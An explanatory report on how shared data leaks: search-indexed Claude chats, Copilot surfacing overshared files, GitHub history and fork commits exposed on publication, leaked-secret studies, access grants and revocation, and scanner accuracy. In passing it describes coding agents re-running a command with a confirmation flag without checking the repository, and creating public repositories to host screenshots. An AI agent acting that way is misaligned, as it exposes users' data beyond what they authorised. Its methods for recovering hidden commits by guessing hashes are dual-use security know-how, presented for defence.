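In July 2026, people found shared conversations from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on Google. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that the results also included documents, spreadsheets and apps made with Claude. According to *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026), the exposed chats contained people's addresses and private keys for cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no list of shared chats, and that nobody can guess or discover a link unless a user shares it. But TechSpot pointed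 out that users sharing a chat were told "anyone with the link" could view it, without a clear warning about search engines.

Two protections on the Claude pages worked against each other. A website's robots.txt file can ask search engines not to fetch certain pages. A "noindex" header tells them to keep a page out of search results, but they have to fetch the page to see the header. *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic was using both, so the robots.txt block stopped Google from reading the noindex header. Google can still list an address it finds on another site without fetching the page.

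After a shared conversation is removed from search results, anyone who saved its link can still open it until the owner stops sharing it.

### AI assistants that search everything a user may read

Files inside a company can also be accessible without being easy to find. Suppose "Everyone except external users" can read a site where a personnel officer saves a plan to close the Leeds office. All 3,000 employees can open the plan, but few would know where to look. An AI assistant that searches everything an employee is allowed to read might reveal it to someone who asks whether any offices will close, even if they didn't know the plan existed.

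Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant of this kind, draws on a company's documents, emails, chats and meetings. In guidance from 2024, Microsoft said that Copilot shows people only information they already have permission to view, but acknowledged that this may include "broadly shared files that the user is unaware of".

Microsoft says Copilot doesn't bypass permissions and that turning it on gives employees no new access, because they could already read the same files. That doesn't help a company that has shared its files too widely. Those permissions may have caused little harm only because nobody came across the files, and Copilot makes it more likely that someone will. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to correct over-sharing before they turn Copilot on.

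Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint permissions to prevent oversharing of data* notes that SharePoint search, like Copilot, draws on everything a user can view, so a colleague could find the plan even without Copilot by searching for the right words. Copilot makes this easier because the colleague can ask an ordinary question.

For the clean-up, Microsoft suggests using reports on recent grants to "Everyone except external users" and on recent organisation-wide and "anyone" links. These reports cover only the last 28 days, so a company also needs to look for older grants. The August 2026 report on individual items can help with this. If a site needs urgent attention, an administrator can restrict it to one chosen group. Copilot then shows the site's content only to that group, but everyone else loses access, including people who need the files for work.

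### Policies that forbid wide grants

Organisations can also block such grants in advance. Google Cloud has an organisation policy that allows grants only to principals from approved customer accounts. It rejects new grants to allUsers, allAuthenticatedUsers and named outsiders, but it doesn't remove existing ones.

This policy also blocks legitimate access. A museum that publishes its photographs from a storage bucket needs to grant access to allUsers, and a company may need to give a supplier's engineers access to a project. Administrators can exempt particular projects, which is another reason to keep public files in a separate project.

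Some companies forbid only personal accounts. Cloudaware recommends that businesses use managed company accounts in Google Cloud instead of accounts such as Gmail, but warns that maintaining company accounts takes more work as the organisation grows. A check for personal accounts also needs to look for built-in groups. Searching the grants for "gmail.com" would find a contractor's personal address but miss allAuthenticatedUsers, which admits every Gmail user.

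In SharePoint, administrators can hide "Everyone except external users" from the People Picker, the box where users choose whom to share with. A reply to Baena (2019), in *People Picker*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, gives the command:

```
Set-SPOTenant -ShowEveryoneExceptExternalUsersClaim:$false
```

This command controls whether people can select a group, but it looks almost identical to the one that restores guests' access to content shared with Everyone. An administrator or agent that confuses the two could restore that access while trying only to change a menu.

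Hiding the group makes accidental grants less likely, but it doesn't remove existing ones. An owner may still be able to give the group access by making a team site Public, since that doesn't involve the People Picker. Microsoft describes the setting as a change to what users can pick on screen, so a company whose agents share files through a programming interface should test whether those agents can still give the group access. Microsoft recommends replacing the built-in groups with groups whose membership the company defines, for example by a rule that includes everyone in sales.

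## Making a code repository public

Making a GitHub repository public lets everyone on the internet read it. It is clearer who gains access than when sharing with a built-in group, but it is easy to underestimate how much they can see. Besides the current files, a repository contains earlier versions of them, discussions among its developers and logs from automated jobs.

### Commits, branches, forks and hashes

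GitHub stores projects in Git, a program that records changes to files. A commit is a snapshot of the project with an author, a message and a link to the previous commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a 40-character string it calculates from the commit's contents. A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work, and following the links back from that commit gives the branch's history.

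A clone is a copy of the repository on someone's computer, and it normally includes the whole history. A fork is a separate repository on GitHub that starts as a copy of another one, called the upstream repository. Developers often fork a project to try out a change, then open a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to accept it.

A repository's contents form three nested sets:

current files ⊆ branch history ⊆ all stored commits

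Making a GitHub repository public can expose more than its current files and branch history, because GitHub can also store commits that no longer belong to any branch. Someone who reads through only the current files before publishing a project has not checked the history or those stored commits.

### What becomes public

GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*, in a June 2026 copy, lists the consequences of switching a repository from private to public. Everyone can see and fork the code, and can read the history and logs of GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests. If those jobs used a shared workflow from another repository, the logs show that repository's name, so publishing one project can reveal that a private one exists.

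Making a repository public also exposes its past commits, issues and pull requests, which the list doesn't mention. All of the repository's commits become visible to everyone, including those that people had pushed (uploaded) to private forks. GitHub explains this on another page, *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, in a version for a server product that it retired in June 2026. Issues and pull requests have no visibility setting of their own, so they become public with the repository.

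| Part of the project | What happens when the repository becomes public |
|---|---|
| Current files | Anyone can read, copy and fork them |
| Past commits | Anyone can read them, including files deleted since |
| Issues and pull requests | Anyone can read them, including closed ones |
| GitHub Actions history and logs | Anyone can read them |
| Private forks | They stay private, but their earlier commits become accessible |
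| Push rulesets | GitHub disables them |
| Secret scanning | GitHub turns it on free of charge |

The last two rows show how a repository can lose one protection against leaked secrets before it gains another. A push ruleset rejects certain uploads, such as very large files or files with a forbidden extension. A team might use one to keep `.pem` files, which often contain private keys, out of its repository. The ruleset stops applying when the repository becomes public, which is when an uploaded key would do the most harm. Secret scanning searches for passwords and keys, but if it starts only after the switch, strangers can already read any secrets it finds.

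### A password deleted in April

Priya is developing a booking tool in a private repository. In March she commits `config.py`, which contains the password to the customer database. A colleague notices in April, so Priya deletes the line with the password and commits the file again. In June the company makes the repository public.

| Where a stranger looks in June | Is the password there? |
|---|---|
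| The current `config.py` | No |
| The March commit | Yes |
| The changes made by the April commit | Yes, as a deleted line |

A clone of the repository includes its commit history, and `git log -p -- config.py` prints every change to that file. A reviewer who read all the current files in June would have found nothing wrong. Making the repository private again would not delete existing clones or cached copies.

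If Priya had also changed the database's password in April, the old one would be useless. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends revoking or replacing a leaked secret first, and notes that this may be enough. It is best to do this before publication, because replacing secrets can be slow. In 2026 a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, left cloud keys and internal passwords in a public repository named "Private CISA" for almost six months. Krebs's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) reports that the agency took more than 48 hours after being alerted to invalidate the cloud keys and many other secrets.

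Personal information has no such remedy. If the March commit had contained customers' home addresses, nobody could have replaced those.

### Commits missing from the history

Some developers squash a project's history into a single commit before they publish it. Squashing hides the old commits but doesn't delete them from GitHub. In *Securely Open-Sourcing on GitHub*, Leon (2024) squashed a test repository and could still open the earlier commits by their hashes. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog.

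According to Leon, dangling commits, which no branch or other reference leads to, remain accessible when a private repository becomes public. A force push creates them by replacing a branch's history on GitHub. Pull requests have a similar effect because GitHub keeps a hidden copy of the proposed branch after the developer deletes it.

A stranger needs a dangling commit's hash to open it, and one place to find the hash is GitHub's public record of events in each repository. In *Hidden GitHub Commits and How to Reveal Them*, the security company Neodyme reported that after a private repository was made public, this record still listed pushes from the private period, with their hashes. In October 2025, GitHub removed some fields from event records but kept the same information available through its main programming interface (GitHub, 2025), so Neodyme's finding needs retesting.

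Strangers can also guess a hash, because GitHub accepts one shortened to as few as four characters if it matches only one object in the repository. Each character has 16 possible values, so a program can try all 65,536 four-character combinations.

Dangling commits often contain what developers wanted to hide. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov used an archive of public GitHub events to find commits that developers had removed by force push since 2020, and those commits contained thousands of secrets that still worked. One gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a tool that Google and IBM use to manage traffic between programs. Istio's team revoked that secret after Brizinov reported it.

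### Forks that share stored commits

GitHub groups a repository, its forks and the forks of those forks into a network. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains that, for efficiency, GitHub stores all of the network's commits together and keeps a separate set of references for each repository. A person who knows the hash of a commit that exists only in a fork can therefore open that commit through the upstream repository's address. GitHub shows the commit's contents, with a banner noting that it belongs to no branch in that repository.

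*Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* (Leon, Truffle Security, 2024) describes three consequences of this design. The first involves deleted forks. If a developer forks a public repository, commits a key to the fork and then deletes the fork, the commit is still available through the original repository. Truffle checked three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 valid keys from deleted forks. Developers had apparently pasted their keys into example files while trying out the software.

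If someone has forked a repository, deleting the original leaves its commits available through the fork, even those added after the fork was created and never copied to it. Leon found that a major technology company had accidentally published a private key for an employee's GitHub account, which had wide access to the company's code. The company deleted the repository, but Leon could still read the key through a fork.

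In the remaining case, a company plans to release a tool and makes a private fork for features it intends to keep to itself. It then makes the original repository public. If the fork had 80 commits of its own by that day and gained 20 more afterwards, the 80 are accessible through the public repository but the 20 are not, because GitHub splits the repository network in two when the original becomes public. Making one repository public therefore exposes work from another that is still labeled "private".

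GitHub called this "expected and documented behavior", according to IT Brew's *Watch out, data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024). GitGuardian says the behavior was first reported to GitHub in 2018, and hikari.noyu.me's *GitHub private repo access control can be circumvented in certain cases* (2020) already described the shared access as common knowledge. Truffle objected that most users expect "private" to be a firm boundary and "delete" to destroy data. Dylan Ayrey, Truffle's chief executive, told IT Brew that Truffle had found many internal versions of big companies' code this way, but the article gives no count.

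Other hosts can avoid the problem. *Accessing Fork Commits via Original Repository* describes a test with the same original repository and fork on GitHub and on Codeberg, a smaller host. GitHub showed the fork's commit through the original repository, while Codeberg returned a "not found" page.

GitHub's design was still in place in late 2026. In a copy from 25 November, GitHub's *Forks* warns that Git data from any repository in a network may be accessible from any other, even after someone deletes a fork. But its table of visibility changes says only that private forks "stay private" and move to separate networks when the upstream repository becomes public, omitting the older page's explicit statement about the forks' earlier commits. A company with private forks should assume that those commits will be exposed unless a test shows otherwise. It can test this by forking a throwaway private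 repository, pushing a harmless commit to the fork, publishing the original, and trying to open the commit's hash through the original while signed out.

### How many repositories contain secrets

Most of the figures on leaked secrets come from companies that sell tools for finding them, including GitGuardian, Wiz and Truffle Security. These companies have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and their methods differ.

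GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34 per cent more than in the previous year. GitGuardian searched about 1.94 billion commits, using fixed patterns for keys with a known format and machine learning for less regular secrets such as passwords. It filtered out likely false alarms and excluded repositories with abnormally high leak rates. The total includes secrets that may no longer work, but more than 64 per cent of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

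In the same study, 3.2 per cent of commits that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author leaked a secret over the year, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits. By December the rate for these commits had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone.

The yearly figure for Claude Code is hard to reconcile with the monthly ones. A rate of 3.2 per cent means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, but GitGuardian reports only 31 for the worst month, August. The fall during the autumn is probably better evidence than the claim of a doubled rate for the whole year. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits for much of 2025, so each had more room for a mistake. GitGuardian identified AI assistance from labels in the commit, so it would have missed agents' code if users had removed the label.

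Coding agents can also leak secrets through their own settings. Claude Code lets a user approve a command with "don't ask again" and saves the approval in a settings file. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found these approvals had exposed 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords, in 1,994 public repositories. A developer who reviews only the program's code before publication could easily overlook the settings file.

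GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of the internal repositories it monitored, but in only 5.6 per cent of the public ones. It attributes the difference to developers taking less care when they expect only colleagues to read their code. However, the two groups may differ in other ways. The internal repositories presumably belong to companies that use GitGuardian's products, while public GitHub also includes millions of small personal projects with little in them. The gap therefore doesn't show how much privacy itself affects developers' habits, but it does suggest that making a company repository public without first searching it for secrets is risky.

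Wiz, which found the Microsoft storage token, studied fewer organisations in more depth. For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz took the 50 private AI companies on a Forbes list, excluded the few with no presence on GitHub, and found verified leaks at 65 per cent of the rest (SecureWorld, *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds*, November 2025). The search covered full commit histories, deleted forks, workflow logs and gists, which are short files that users share on GitHub. One company's deleted fork contained a token that gave access to about 1,000 private AI models.

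Wiz also searched repositories belonging to the companies' employees and contributors. One company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub but no public repositories. The 65 per cent therefore includes any company whose secrets had leaked somewhere on GitHub, even if the leak was outside its own repositories.

A newer count, Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), used a snapshot of 224 million public repositories, taken in August 2025 to train AI models. The snapshot contained only the files on each repository's default branch, without the commit history, so a password like Priya's, deleted before the repository was made public, would not appear in the count. In July 2026, Truffle tested the credentials it had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half had been exposed for more than two years.

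None of these studies separates repositories that went from private to public from those that were public from the start. They show that repositories often contain secrets, but not how often a visibility change exposed them.

### Scanning the full history first

A search for secrets before publication has to cover the repository's history as well as its current files. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning*, its scanner covers every commit on every branch. It also searches issues, pull requests, discussions and wikis, which matters because GitHub (2024) found more than 100,000 unique secrets outside code that year.

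Access to the scanner is most limited before publication, when it would be most useful. It is free for public repositories, but an organisation has to pay for Secret Protection to use it continuously on private ones, though it can run a one-off assessment of its code for free. Private repositories in ordinary personal accounts don't qualify, so their owners need an outside tool such as TruffleHog or GitGuardian's ggshield.

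Even a full scan has gaps:

- It can miss secrets in unfamiliar formats. GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads that contain recognisable secrets, roughly halves the rate at which those secrets reach public code, by Truffle's estimate. But 51.8 per cent of the working credentials in Truffle's 2026 count had a format that push protection doesn't recognise.
- GitHub's list of what it scans doesn't include Actions logs.
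- A search for secrets doesn't look for customer records, unreleased plans or rude remarks about a client.
- A scan of every branch misses dangling commits and those that exist only in a fork.

TruffleHog has an experimental mode for the last of these. In *TruffleHog now finds all Deleted & Private Commits on GitHub*, Leon explains that it tries every possible shortened hash and asks GitHub whether each one exists. If two objects share the same opening characters, GitHub returns neither. For *n* stored objects and a shortened hash of *k* characters, the expected number of such clashes is about

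*n*(*n* − 1) / (2 × 16ᵏ)

With 1,000 objects, four characters would produce about 7.6 clashes, and five about 0.5. TruffleHog picks the shortest length that keeps the expected number of clashes within a limit, which is one by default. Here it would choose five, which means trying about a million combinations. This takes around 20 minutes for a small repository and can take hours for a large one. A clash can still hide a commit.

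### Publishing a copy without the history

A safer approach is to leave the old repository private and publish the current files in a new one. Leon recommends deleting the project's `.git` folder, which holds its history, then starting a new history and pushing it to a new public repository. The old commits, issues, logs and forks then stay private.

Leon's instructions have one weakness. They use `git add .`, which adds nearly everything in the folder, and GitHub advises against this command because it can pick up files by accident. A developer's working folder may contain notes or test data that were never in the repository. Git skips files named in the project's `.gitignore` list, but a developer can also keep a personal list of exclusions inside the `.git` folder, and deleting the folder deletes that list. Starting from a fresh clone avoids this, because a clone contains only files that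 somebody has committed:

```
git clone <address of private repository> public-copy
cd public-copy
rm -rf .git
git init
git add .
git commit -m "First public version"
```

This method still publishes any secret in the current files, so those files need a scan too. It also discards information that an open-source project may want, such as who wrote each part and why. Priya's company might accept that loss for a small booking tool but not for a project with ten years of outside contributions.

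The company could instead rewrite the history to remove the sensitive parts, using a tool such as git-filter-repo. GitHub warns that the old commits may remain in clones, forks, pull requests and its own cached pages. A colleague with an old clone can also restore the deleted data with an ordinary push. For publication, pushing the cleaned history to a new repository leaves behind the old one's pull requests and forks.

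### A flag that accepts the consequences

GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, requires an extra flag for a visibility change:

```
gh repo edit acme/booking-tool --visibility public \
  --accept-visibility-change-consequences
```

GitHub's *gh-repo-edit* (2026) lists four possible consequences of changing a repository's visibility: losing stars and watchers (users' bookmarks and subscriptions), detaching public forks, disabling push rulesets, and giving access to Actions history and logs. It links to a page with more information, but doesn't mention past commits or private forks.

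The flag makes it harder to change a repository's visibility by accident, much as Google's extra parameter does for transferring a Drive file. But it works the same way whether the repository holds one harmless file or ten years of customer data. The long name may make a person pause, but an agent that gets an error for leaving the flag out can add it and run the command again without looking at the repository.

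Older versions of the program don't require the flag. The manual packaged with Debian 13, a version of Linux, doesn't list it, and its only warning is about losing stars and watchers when a repository becomes private. The flag also doesn't apply when software sends a request directly to GitHub's programming interface, or when an agent creates a new public repository, as some have done to host screenshots.

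To make a repository public on GitHub's website, the user had to type the repository's name, according to a November 2025 copy of GitHub's instructions. This step checks that the user has chosen the right repository, but not what the repository contains. The June 2026 version of the instructions describes a button marked "I have read and understand these effects".

An organisation's owners can also allow only themselves to change a repository's visibility. An agent with an ordinary developer's credentials then can't publish a repository that way, whatever flags it adds to the command, but an agent with an owner's credentials still can.

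## Later files, later members and what revoking access leaves behind

GitHub's confirmation steps for making a repository public apply only at the time of the change. Many grants keep giving new access later, as people add files, join groups and share with others. Removing such a grant doesn't always restore people's earlier access, and it can't recover what they have already copied.

### From Monday to Friday

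On Monday, Anna checks her folder "Office move", which holds only a timetable and a floor plan. She then gives view access to a Google Group run by Tom's removal firm.

| Day | Event | Files | Group members | Person-file pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Anna shares the folder | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wednesday | Tom's firm adds Uma to the group | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Friday | Anna's colleague Ben saves a draft contract with a rival firm in the folder | 3 | 3 | 9 |

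Anna's share was correct on Monday, and nobody has changed the folder's permissions since. But three people at Tom's firm can now read their rival's contract. Ben may not know that the group has access, and Anna may not know about the contract. If an agent files the contract for Ben, it uses an ordinary save command, so a check that covers only sharing commands would miss the exposure.

New files and new members multiply each other's effect. If a folder starts with *F* files and a group with *m* members, and each week people add *a* files and *j* members, the number of pairs after *w* weeks is

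(*F* + *aw*) × (*m* + *jw*)

Sharing a folder of 40 files with a group of 25 people creates 1,000 file-person pairs. If the folder gains five files and the group gains one member each week, there are 90 × 35 = 3,150 pairs after ten weeks.

Leaving a group can also remove a person's access. Google says people who leave a Chat space lose access to its shared folders unless they also have access individually or through another group.

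### Grants that cover future tables

In Snowflake, a data platform, one word determines whether a grant covers later tables:

```
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES
  IN SCHEMA prod.finance TO ROLE analyst;
GRANT INHERITED SELECT ON ALL TABLES
  IN SCHEMA prod.finance TO ROLE analyst;
```

A Snowflake grant on a schema's tables normally covers only the tables that exist when the command runs. Adding INHERITED extends the grant to any table later created in, moved to or cloned into the schema, according to Snowflake's *Managing access with inherited grants*. Snowflake recommends omitting INHERITED when somebody should review new tables before others can read them. An inherited grant on a whole account also covers users' personal databases, including those created later.

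In the database system PostgreSQL, the command ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES affects only objects created after it runs. Comparing access just before and just after the command would show no difference, even though it could expose hundreds of new tables over the following year.

If an administrator denies a privilege on a Databricks catalogue or schema, the denial also applies to tables added later.

### Editors who share with others

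By default, an Editor of a Drive file can change who else has access, as Stony Brook University's *Controlling Google Docs Sharing Permissions* explains. The owner can prevent this by turning off "Editors can change permissions and share", but a 2025 change weakened that protection for files in shared folders.

Suppose Anna turns the setting off for a budget file and puts the file in a folder where Ben is an Editor. Ben can't share the budget directly, but he can share the folder with Tom, who can then open the budget.

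If Anna had turned the setting off before October 2025, when Google began adding limited access to such files, Ben would not expose the budget by sharing the folder. Sharing a folder can therefore expose one file but not another with the same setting.

Anna can reduce the risk by turning the setting off for the folder as well. According to a 2024 copy of Google's developer guide, only the owner can then share a My Drive folder. The setting has no effect in shared drives. According to Google's *How file access works in shared drives*, Contributors can share files there, and Content managers can also share folders, unless the drive's restrictions prevent it.

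Viewers can't share the original file, but by default they can download, print or copy it. They can then send their copies to others without the owner's permission.

### Three meanings of undo

Someone who regrets sharing a folder may want to do any of three things:

- Remove the new grant, so that it no longer gives the recipient access.
- Restore the earlier grants, so that everyone has exactly the access they had before.
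- Recover the content, so that nobody keeps what they read or copied.

Removing the grant usually takes one command, but recovering the content is usually impossible. Restoring the earlier grants can be easy or impossible, depending on what the platform deleted.

Deleting a new grant restores the earlier permissions only if the same grant didn't already exist, the share changed nothing else, and the removal command deletes nothing else. The platform stores a repeated grant only once, so deleting it also removes the original. Several common removal commands delete more than the new grant, and some leave access that the user meant to remove. The table draws on documentation from Google, Microsoft and Snowflake.

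| Command | Effect beyond the grant it names |
|---|---|
| Remove Tom from a My Drive folder | He keeps any higher role that someone gave him on a single file |
| Remove Tom from a shared drive | He also loses access to files and folders there that someone shared with him directly |
| Stop sharing a SharePoint folder with Tom | He also loses his permissions on all files and subfolders below it |
| Revoke access to one Snowflake table covered by an inherited grant | The command appears to succeed, but the role can still read the table |

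If Tom was an Editor and shared a file with Uma, removing Tom doesn't remove Uma's grant. The owner has to find and remove it separately.

### When removal deletes older grants

Tom can edit a price list in a SharePoint folder of 20 files. A colleague shares the whole folder with him for viewing by mistake, then stops sharing it. Tom loses access to the price list as well as the 19 files he should not have seen. Microsoft recommends stopping sharing for a different reason, to remove an older edit permission before sharing the folder again for viewing only.

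Removing a group from a library's permission list can do more damage. Microsoft warns that this also removes the group from items with unique permissions and that "Restoring them will not be possible." If 40 of a library's 300 files have unique permissions, removing a group of 50 people from the library would also remove the group's permissions on any of those 40 files that listed it.

If the administrator adds the group back to the library, its members regain access to the 260 files that inherit permissions. The other 40 keep their own lists, which no longer include the group. If the 50 members have no other access to those files, 50 × 40 = 2,000 person-file pairs remain unrestored. Someone can add the group back to each file by hand, but only if they know which files included it and with what role. Sharing a folder with the modern Share button would give the group access to all the files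 in it with unique permissions, including any from which someone had deliberately excluded the group.

Restoring inheritance is not a safe way to undo a share either, because it also deletes the item's older grants. Microsoft's archived post *Permissions modified on sub-sites, items when changing inheritance of parent sites, items* reports that in older versions of SharePoint, restoring inheritance on a site also reset permissions on every subsite, folder and document below it. Some people lost access, while others could open private documents. The only built-in remedy was to restore the database.

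The command may have a more limited effect on a library. A forum member replying to Le Corre (2018), in *Re-apply permissions on documents*, wrote that folders and files below the library keep any unique permissions they already have. These accounts concern different levels of SharePoint and perhaps different versions, so an administrator should test the command on a spare site first. Administrators also cannot restore inheritance on a folder that holds more than 100,000 items.

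### What a saved permission list needs

An organisation has a better chance of restoring earlier grants if it saves them before the change. In Drive, the program that saves them has to request the additional fields Google lists, because the default response may omit the email address needed to recreate a grant to a user or group.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| emailAddress or domain | The program can't recreate the grant |
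| expirationTime | A temporary grant comes back as a permanent one |
| allowFileDiscovery | A file may become easier or harder to find through search than before |
| permissionDetails | The program may recreate an inherited grant as a direct one, which remains if someone later removes the person from the folder |

The copy should also record whether each folder inherits permissions and whether editors can share. It has to cover every item below the folder, because removing access in SharePoint can change the permission list of any item that has its own.

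A program that restores many grants to one Google Drive file must make the changes one at a time. Drive doesn't support simultaneous permission changes to the same file and applies only the last one, according to a January 2026 copy of Google's documentation in Debian's *drive_v3.permissions.html*.

A backup may restore files without their permissions. N-able's *Microsoft 365 SharePoint Permissions*, a guide to the company's backup software, explains that if an administrator turns off the option to restore permissions, recovered items inherit the permissions of their parent. If a salary folder were recovered this way, everyone who can read the folder above it could read it too.

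Even with a complete list, some changes are irreversible, such as turning off limited access on a single converted Drive file. According to Microsoft, removing a OneDrive sharing link deletes it permanently, so the owner would have to create and send a new one.

A temporary block is easier to reverse than a deletion. If a manager blocks outside sharing on a Google shared drive, outsiders lose access but Drive keeps their grants, so they regain access when the manager allows outside sharing again. This is useful while someone investigates a mistake, but any unwanted grants need deleting before the manager lifts the block.

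### Copies that remain after access ends

Changing a file's permissions does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Content that was public can also remain in search engine caches, in clones, and in commits that GitHub still serves by hash.

Lasso, which sells security products for generative AI, found such copies after one of its private repositories was briefly public by mistake. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that GitHub returned a "not found" error for the repository, but Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, still returned its content. The source was apparently a copy stored by Microsoft's search engine, Bing. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the repository existed but didn't provide its data.

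The researchers then listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024. For those that GitHub no longer showed, they searched Bing for stored pages and scanned the pages for secrets. They recovered content from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The content included more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets, as well as the names of more than 100 internal software packages. An attacker could use these names to trick a company's systems into installing a malicious package with the same name.

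Lasso counted 20,580 repositories with content in Bing's cache but doesn't report testing each one through Copilot. The count includes both deleted repositories and those made private, because GitHub returns the same error for both. Lasso collected whatever pages Bing had stored, so the count doesn't show how many repositories could be recovered in full.

Microsoft classified the problem as low severity and called the caching behaviour acceptable, but removed Bing's links to cached pages and closed public access to the site that held them. According to Lasso's article, this happened within two weeks. A Lasso press release (2025) dates the warning to November 2024 and Microsoft's restriction to January 2025.

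The change stopped people from opening the cached pages directly, but Copilot could still use them. On 14 January 2025, after the change, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that GitHub no longer showed. The test doesn't establish whether Copilot can still do this. Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace or revoke any exposed keys.

### What expiry dates can limit

An expiry date ends a grant without anyone having to remember to revoke it. If Anna's Monday share had expired on Thursday, Tom's firm could not have opened Friday's contract through it. In the example of the growing folder and group, a four-week expiry would have ended access when it covered 60 × 29 = 1,740 pairs, before it reached 3,150 in week ten.

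In November 2025, Google's *Set sharing expirations on files and folders in shared drives* announced that users could set expiry dates in the sharing window for shared drives, as they already could in My Drive. But users still can't set an expiry date for Editors of a folder, who can add files and may be able to share with others. An owner can instead make someone a temporary Viewer of the folder and a temporary Editor of the few files they need to change.

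When a person's temporary Editor access to a file ends, they keep whatever role they have on its folder. In My Drive, they previously lost access to the file completely. Anyone who still relies on expiry to remove a reader will now leave that reader with access.

Drive also allows expiry dates only on access granted to users and groups, not on wider grants to a whole organisation or anyone with a link. The date can be at most a year away. These limits still appeared in an October 2025 copy of the documentation from Debian.

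An expiry date is most useful when someone needs access for a known period, such as the weeks of an office move. It doesn't remove grants that the recipient made to other people, and it can't recover downloaded copies. People can also extend it without checking what the grant now covers. The Microsoft researchers who exposed 38 terabytes of data through a storage token had extended the token's expiry date by 30 years.

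## Finding sensitive content before a folder or drive is shared

The best time to look for sensitive content is before sharing, because nobody can recall a file that a recipient has already copied. A file count doesn't show whether a folder contains anything sensitive. Suppose Nadia wants to share a folder called "Rebrand" with a design agency. Of its 300 files, 297 are drafts of brochures and posters. The other three are a payroll sheet, a photograph of an employee's passport and a memo about planned job cuts. The payroll sheet alone is reason enough not to share the folder, but removing it would only lower the count to 299.

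### Four ways to recognise a sensitive file

The simplest scanners search a file's text for strings in a known format, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. Card numbers include a check digit, which lets the scanner reject most other numbers. Starting from the right, the scanner doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. One random number in ten passes this test, so if Nadia's drafts contain 50 sixteen-digit order numbers, about five will look like payment cards.

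Data loss prevention (DLP) tools scan content and restrict what people can do with it. According to Google's *DLP for Drive FAQ*, Drive's ready-made detectors combine patterns with other clues to estimate the probability of a match. Administrators can choose how many matches a file needs to trigger a rule. Requiring ten Social Security numbers instead of one would reduce false alarms, but would miss a letter containing one person's number.

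Exact matching compares the text with a table of real records, such as staff names and employee numbers. It is much less likely to flag an order number as personal data, but it misses employees who joined after the last update to the table. Microsoft says administrators who use its version to label files in Office apps must combine it with at least one other detector.

A trained classifier learns from examples. For a custom model in Drive, Google requires staff to label at least 100 files for each category, such as Confidential or Public, and recommends files of at least 500 characters. The model is trained on 75 per cent of the labelled files and tested on the rest. It could learn to recognise a payroll sheet that contains no account numbers, but it might miss contracts if all the Confidential examples were CVs.

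A language model can instead label files by following written instructions. In August 2026, Google (2026) opened a beta test in which its Gemini models read Drive files and label them according to an administrator's description of each category. An instruction to treat plans for job cuts as confidential could catch Nadia's memo, which contains no numbers that would mark it as sensitive. But Google acknowledges that Gemini sometimes gives identical files different labels.

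These methods all work on text. To check the passport photograph, the scanner first has to extract its text with optical character recognition (OCR).

### Precision and recall in a folder of 300

Recall is the share of sensitive files that a scanner flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are sensitive. Suppose a scanner flags the payroll sheet and the passport, misses the memo, and wrongly flags 15 of the 297 drafts:

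recall = 2 / 3 = 67 per cent

precision = 2 / 17 = 12 per cent

The scanner classified 284 of the 300 files correctly (95 per cent). A scanner that flagged nothing would get 99 per cent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when sensitive files are rare.

Precision depends heavily on how common sensitive files are. If *p* is their share of the folder, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless files that the scanner wrongly flags, then

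precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the folder held 120 sensitive files, the same scanner would flag 80 of them and 9 harmless ones, for a precision of 90 per cent. The share of sensitive files in this example is close to what the security company Metomic found when it scanned about 6.5 million Google Drive files around 2023. It classed 40.2 per cent as sensitive, according to Malwarebytes. That figure depends on what Metomic counted as sensitive, and a folder of brochure drafts may have a far lower share.

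Low precision is tolerable if a person reviews the results, because Nadia has to open only 17 files instead of 300. It is a bigger problem if any flag automatically stops the share. A scanner that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless files would stop about 95 per cent of harmless 300-file folders (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

The recall a company needs also depends on what it does after a file is flagged. Google rates a custom model as highly accurate if its recall is above 80 per cent. A model with an 80 per cent chance of catching each of Nadia's three sensitive files has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one, which would be enough to stop the share, but only a 51 per cent chance of catching all three. If Nadia removed the flagged files and shared the rest, she would expose at least one sensitive file about half the time.

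Google's recall score also doesn't count false alarms. The test files come from a collection with roughly equal numbers in each category, so the score is a poor guide to how many of Nadia's 297 drafts the model would flag.

### Measured performance on text and images

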